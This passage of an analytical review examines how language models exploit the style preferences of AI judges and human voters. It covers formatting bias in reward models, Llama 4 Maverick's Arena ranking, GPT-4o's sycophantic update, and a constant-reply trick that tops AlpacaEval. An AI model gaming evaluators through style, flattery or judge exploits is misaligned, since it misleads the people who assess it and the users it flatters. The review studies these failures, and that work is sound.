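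The comparison has some weaknesses. Lee and colleagues chose the final version of every model partly by asking an AI judge to compare its answers with the starting model's, so AI feedback also influenced the "human" arm. Summaries are also short, which leaves little room for headings, bold type or lists. The researchers deleted stray periods and spaces that both kinds of training had added to the ends of summaries, so people never saw this small case of style exploitation.

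These experiments all used models that are now several years old. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review from April 2026, still relies on Lee and colleagues for how close AI feedback comes to human feedback, and it lists the effect of an AI judge's bias on later training as a key question. According to a book with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers now use AI judges to score answers against written rubrics as well as to pick winners. Explicit criteria might reduce the reward for style, but the 2023 comparisons did not test them.

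### Bold type and lists in preference data

Length was the main concern in 2023. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) followed formatting through the same stages, from preferences to reward models to trained chat models. They first counted how often preferred and rejected answers contained various formats. The table lists the figure for preferred answers first.

| Data | Evaluator | Contains bold | Contains a list | Average words |
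|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | People | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 192 / 160 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 325 / 239 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 198 / 175 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually has stronger format preferences than people. The AlpacaEval figures for bold and length fit that conclusion, but the evaluators judged different answers. Every AlpacaEval comparison includes an answer from the same strong baseline model. If that model often uses bold type and usually wins, bold will be common among the preferred answers even if the judge ignores it.

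In UltraFeedback, by contrast, the gaps for bold and length were proportionally smaller than in the human votes. GPT-4 had rated those answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Lists were about 1.2 times as common among preferred answers in all three datasets. These counts don't show that format influences GPT-4 more than it influences people, but they suggest that detailed criteria affect how much format matters.

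A second test removed a format from an answer and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the version with a list 76% and the version with emoji 87%. No people judged these pairs. The closest human comparison, though a weak one, comes from Soumik's two annotators, who chose markdown over plain prose 57% of the time.

### A few hundred biased examples

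Zhang and colleagues also measured how little biased data a reward model needs to acquire a format preference. They took a set of UltraFeedback preferences, removed every example containing bold type or lists, and added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version of an answer always beat the plain one. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred each format.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
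|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% amounts to at most about 500 pairs. The other data contained no bold type or lists, so only these pairs carried any information about them, and their labels all favored the formatted response. How consistently the labels favor a format matters more than how much of the dataset contains it. If a crowd preferred bold type 55% of the time, it would take 5,000 such pairs to give bold type a surplus of 500 votes, and the reward model would still learn a much weaker preference.

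The bias then spread to the chat models. Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold type and lists, and DPO with any of these reward models, even the one without added pairs, made it use more. A less formatted version of Llama 3 came to use far more of both when training alternated between writing new answers and having the reward model label them than when it trained on one fixed set of answers. The fixed set held 60,000 pairs but had about the same effect as a single round with 20,000. Repeated access to the reward model seems to have mattered more than the amount of data.

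### Whether AI judges inherit human preferences

AI judges may favor lists because they were trained on human labels, in which case the bias comes from people and it would be misleading to blame AI feedback. Results from one open reward model, FsfairX, offer some support for this. It was trained on a mixture of preference datasets in which bold type, lists, links and an affirmative tone were more common in preferred answers, while emoji and exclamation marks were less common. In the edited pairs, the model's preferences matched the direction of the training data for all six features.

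The preferences of another model, Zephyr, don't match its training data, UltraFeedback, although Zhang and colleagues describe these as consistent too. Exclamation marks were slightly less common among UltraFeedback's preferred answers, but Zephyr chose them 72% of the time. Bold type was slightly more common, but Zephyr chose it only 37.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues had similarly mixed results when they tried to trace reward models' preferences to the Skywork labels.

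Reward models are trained on preference labels, so their biases are easier to trace to those labels. General-purpose judges such as GPT-4 Turbo first learn from large amounts of ordinary text. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that base models and their chat versions mostly prefer the same things, which suggests that preference labels are not the main source of those preferences. The reward model in the first row of the table above fits this finding, since it favored bold type without having seen any in its preference data. But the effect is small for a test of 200 pairs, and the model started from a chat version of Llama 3 that may already have learned to favor bold type in earlier training.

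These findings are compatible if the direction and the strength of a preference have different origins. A model may learn to associate lists with careful writing from the text it was first trained on, and later training may make it act on that association more consistently. Consistent with this, the chat versions in Li and colleagues' study were far more decisive than the base models. Both the direction and the strength would then come from people, the direction from writers and the strength perhaps from raters.

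Of the AI judges' style preferences, the one for emoji seems the least likely to have come from human raters. In Arena's regression, emoji had almost no effect on human votes, yet GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred the versions that had them. But the workers who label data for OpenAI may have different tastes from Arena's visitors, so the model could still have learned this preference from people.

### How far training can exploit a preference

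The effect of style on a model's chance of winning, measured in log-odds, is roughly

inflation ≈ w × Δs

Here w is the weight that an evaluator gives a style feature, and Δs is how far training shifts that feature, in standard deviations. A feature with a small weight can still have a large effect if the shift is large. Suppose an evaluator gives content a weight of 1.0 and formatting a weight of 0.2. If training improves content by 0.2 standard deviations and increases formatting by 3, content adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning and formatting adds 0.6. The win rate against an equal opponent rises from 50% to 69%, but would have risen only to 55% from the better content alone. This is a realistic danger because, as Zhang and colleagues note, models can change their formatting much more easily than they can improve their content.

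A larger weight also produces a larger shift. Under the PPO objective, if a feature is initially normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty moves its average by w/λ. The inflation is then w²/λ, so doubling the weight quadruples it.

A consistent judge may therefore be easier to exploit than a noisy crowd with the same bias. Suppose both would choose the more formatted of two equally good answers 70% of the time when they differ by one standard deviation. The judge does so reliably, but chance reverses a quarter of the crowd's votes, which lowers its observed rate to 60%. A reward model would learn a weight of 0.85 from the judge and 0.41 from the crowd. With λ at 0.5, and no change in content, the results would be:

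| Trained on | Shift in formatting | Win rate with the AI judge | Win rate with the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge's labels | 1.7 | 81% | 65% |
| Crowd's labels | 0.8 | 67% | 58% |

The model trained on AI feedback does better with both the AI judge and human voters, although the voters share all of the judge's biases. Using human voters instead of the AI judge to rank the models would therefore not remove the extra inflation in its score.

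An AI judge can be queried without limit, so it can label new answers after every round of training, which people can't do. This could widen the gap, because repeated labeling pushed Zhang and colleagues' models furthest toward bold type and lists.

The example leaves out two things that work in the other direction. Developers tune λ for each run, and lowering it to about 0.24 for the crowd's labels would produce the same shift as the judge's labels do. Noise can also make style exploitation worse, because a reward model that can't learn what raters thought of the content learns an easier feature instead, as the one trained on WebGPT did with length.

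Lee and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on whether a model exploits an AI judge more when the judge scores its answers throughout training, and they found no increase. They trained one summarization model with an AI judge scoring every new answer and another with a reward model that had learned from the same judge. People preferred the first model's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, and the second model's 68% of the time. Adjusting for length lowered both figures by nine points, so using the judge directly produced better summaries without making their success depend more on length.

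## Style gaming on live leaderboards

Companies rarely publish details of how they tune their chat models, so a high score is harder to trace to style on a live leaderboard than in a research experiment. In the best-documented case, Llama 4 Maverick, outsiders could at least compare the version Meta entered in Arena in spring 2025 with the version it released for anyone to download.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

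In its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta said that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on Arena. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12, as the news site The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AINews notes that it scored below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

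Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. In them, the model consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. The downloadable version was more concise and much less expressive.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to optimize for human preference. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customized models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta had not explained that the score did not apply to the downloadable model.

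A Meta spokesperson said the experimental version was one of many variants the company had tried, a "chat optimized version" that also performed well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets. He said users were seeing uneven quality because services were still adjusting their installations. Such problems could have lowered the downloadable model's rank, but they would not explain why the experimental version wrote longer answers full of emoji.

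People cast the votes that put the experimental version in second place, so an AI judge's taste was not directly responsible for the ranking. Meta said it tuned the version for better conversation, but did not say whether the preferences it used came from people, a reward model or an AI judge.

The experimental version kept much of its gain under style control. The Decoder reports that it fell from second to fifth place when length, headers, lists and bold text were held equal. Its score dropped from 1417 to 1307, but style control changes every model's score, so the 110-point difference does not measure how much style contributed.

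The four measured features therefore seem to explain only a small part of the 30-place gap between the two versions. But the downloadable version might also have risen under the same correction, since its answers were shorter. Many models had nearly equal scores, so 30 places may not mean a large difference in strength. The rest of the gap could reflect better content or aspects of style that the correction missed. When Arena added emoji and tone to the regression, the experimental version was among the models that dropped in rank. Tone is the more likely reason, since emoji had almost no effect on the average vote.

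### Luck and style in private testing

The experimental Maverick was also one of many models Meta had tried on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. Arena's published rules (LMSYS, 2024) let companies test unreleased models anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw models.

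Testing many variants and publishing the best one inflates the score even if they are all equally good. Each measured score contains some random error because the number of votes is limited, and the variant with the highest score has probably had good luck. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected result is

expected score of the best of n = true score + c × standard error

where c depends on the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points on Arena's scale, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. In its response to the paper, Arena gives a similar figure of about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect disappears as new votes come in.

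Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a much larger gain, although the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena fairly objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores are spread. But real variants do differ, and if a company picks one that voters truly prefer, new votes will not erase its advantage.

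As a small test, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The model is from the AI company Cohere, where several of the researchers work. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a 17-point gap is indeed well within the expected noise.

Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. This 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. But Singh and colleagues say these were the highest and lowest scores they obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller. Both versions had done well on Cohere's internal tests, but the experiment does not show whether the higher-scoring version had better content or a more appealing style.

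That distinction matters because new votes and style control correct different problems:

| Why a variant scored highest | Effect of new votes | Effect of style control |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Advantage disappears | Advantage remains |
| Style that voters overvalue | Advantage remains | Advantage shrinks if the regression measures that style |
| Better content | Advantage remains | Advantage mostly remains |

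A model variant that wins a private test by being wordier will probably keep its lead on the live leaderboard, because the new voters probably have much the same tastes. Arena overlooks this effect of style when it argues that any sizable boost must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that a benchmark should help companies find their best model.

The effect of style could be larger than that of luck. Suppose 27 variants have equally good content, but their typical answer lengths vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale Arena uses for style control. The wordiest would be about 2.00 standard deviations, or one unit, above the average. At Arena's 2024 length coefficient, that is worth about 43 points, compared with about 13 points from luck after 3,000 votes each.

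A company can exploit voters' tastes by choosing among finished models, without training on anyone's preferences. This may have happened with Maverick. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a company that privately tested 27 variants before releasing one that ranked second. But luck alone cannot plausibly explain the fall from second to 32nd, and the published battles show that the two versions wrote very differently.

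### Training on Arena data

Private testing also gives companies data. Under the 2024 rules, LMSYS offered them samples of up to 20% of the votes on their unreleased models. A company that runs its model on its own servers also receives every prompt that users send to it. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if near-duplicates are included. A company could gain from preparing for repeated prompts without changing its model's style.

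To estimate the benefit of training on Arena battles, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, varying only the share of training examples that came from those battles. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
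| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. They also warn of overfitting to Arena, since MMLU scores fell slightly. Arena objects that the experiment involved no human votes. The result is therefore evidence about an AI-judged leaderboard, even though the training data came from a human-voted one.

These win rates are also not clear evidence of style exploitation, because they don't separate better content from a style that GPT-4o favors. The model may have learned to handle the kinds of questions that Arena's users ask. MMLU scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model can become better at conversation without learning more facts.

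In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained image models on 5 million votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's live, human-voted text-to-image leaderboard. Training on Arena votes can therefore help a model climb such a leaderboard, although the criteria may account for part of the gain. This result concerns images, so it does not show how the same approach would affect the length or formatting of text. The gain is also not necessarily gaming, since people may have good reasons to prefer the new images.

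### Arena's rules since Maverick

Arena's current policy would prevent a direct repeat of the Maverick case. A company that wants a score before releasing its model publicly must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it plans to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The company must also make the model public within two weeks of the score's release.

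The policy, last updated in April 2026, also deals with scores inflated by luck. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In 2025, Arena had planned to do this only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Companies can still test multiple variants and withdraw those that do badly. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every result and setting a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time.

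None of these rules stops a company from releasing the wordy, cheerful model that did best in private tests. Style control reduces the benefit, but only for features in the regression. Arena's optional factuality ranking, introduced in July 2026, discourages another tactic, impressing voters with confident but false detail. If only one of two answers makes checkable claims and those claims are mostly false, Arena counts that answer as the loser on factuality. An answer that makes no claims receives no penalty.

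A company that wants a high rank on launch day now needs a high score from AutoEval, Arena's reward model, because too few people have voted by then. If AutoEval exaggerates voters' preference for length, as the WebGPT reward model did, a wordy model could rank higher at launch than it will once people have voted. AutoEval's close correlation with the live rankings is weak evidence that it would accurately rank a model tuned specifically to exploit it.

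Arena's changelog from May to October 2026 does not attribute any model's removal or rescoring to style gaming. Companies may have stopped submitting special versions, or they may now release the same style-tuned models they test. The second practice would break no rule and would be much harder to detect, because there would be no plainer versions to compare with them.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

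Human approval can also mislead a developer when no leaderboard is involved. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

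User ratings played a part. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and acknowledges that such feedback can favor more agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also found cases where memory made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

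OpenAI's checks then failed to stop the release. Its automated tests had good results, but none of them measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so flattery that won approval in training would probably win it in the trial too.

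OpenAI presumably also used a reward model in the tuning to predict users' ratings, as in ordinary RLHF, and that model could have exaggerated a mild human preference. OpenAI does not describe its primary reward signal in enough detail to show whether it included AI feedback.

AI judges might not have prevented the problem. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose flattering answers more often than people did.

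The update is only partly a case of style bias, because although praise can be a matter of tone, endorsing a bad decision changes the advice itself. Style control would help little here. OpenAI did not include it in its account, and correcting for length and formatting would not remove flattery. Even a control for tone could miss a calm, polite answer that just agrees with the user.

### A failure specific to AI judges

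The evidence of style gaming is less direct on AI-judged leaderboards. Open models fell in rank when AlpacaEval controlled for length, which is consistent with style exploitation but does not show that people would have judged the same answers differently.

A different kind of gaming depends on the AI judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues found that a system returning the same uninformative reply to every prompt could reach a top score on AlpacaEval. Such a system would do badly on Arena, because a person who asks for a recipe and gets an irrelevant reply has no reason to vote for it. The failure comes from how a language model processes the text it judges, and human voters have no equivalent weakness.

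The constant reply's win is not style bias, because the reply had no useful content and did not win by being better organized or more pleasant to read. Length control does not fix the problem, because it removes only the effect of length on a verdict.

The result therefore shows that an AI judge can fail where human voters would not, but it does not show that AI judges favor length or bullet points more than people do. This kind of failure is also easier to catch than style exploitation, because anyone who read a few of the replies would see that something was wrong, whereas a padded or overly cheerful answer can look like an ordinary good one.
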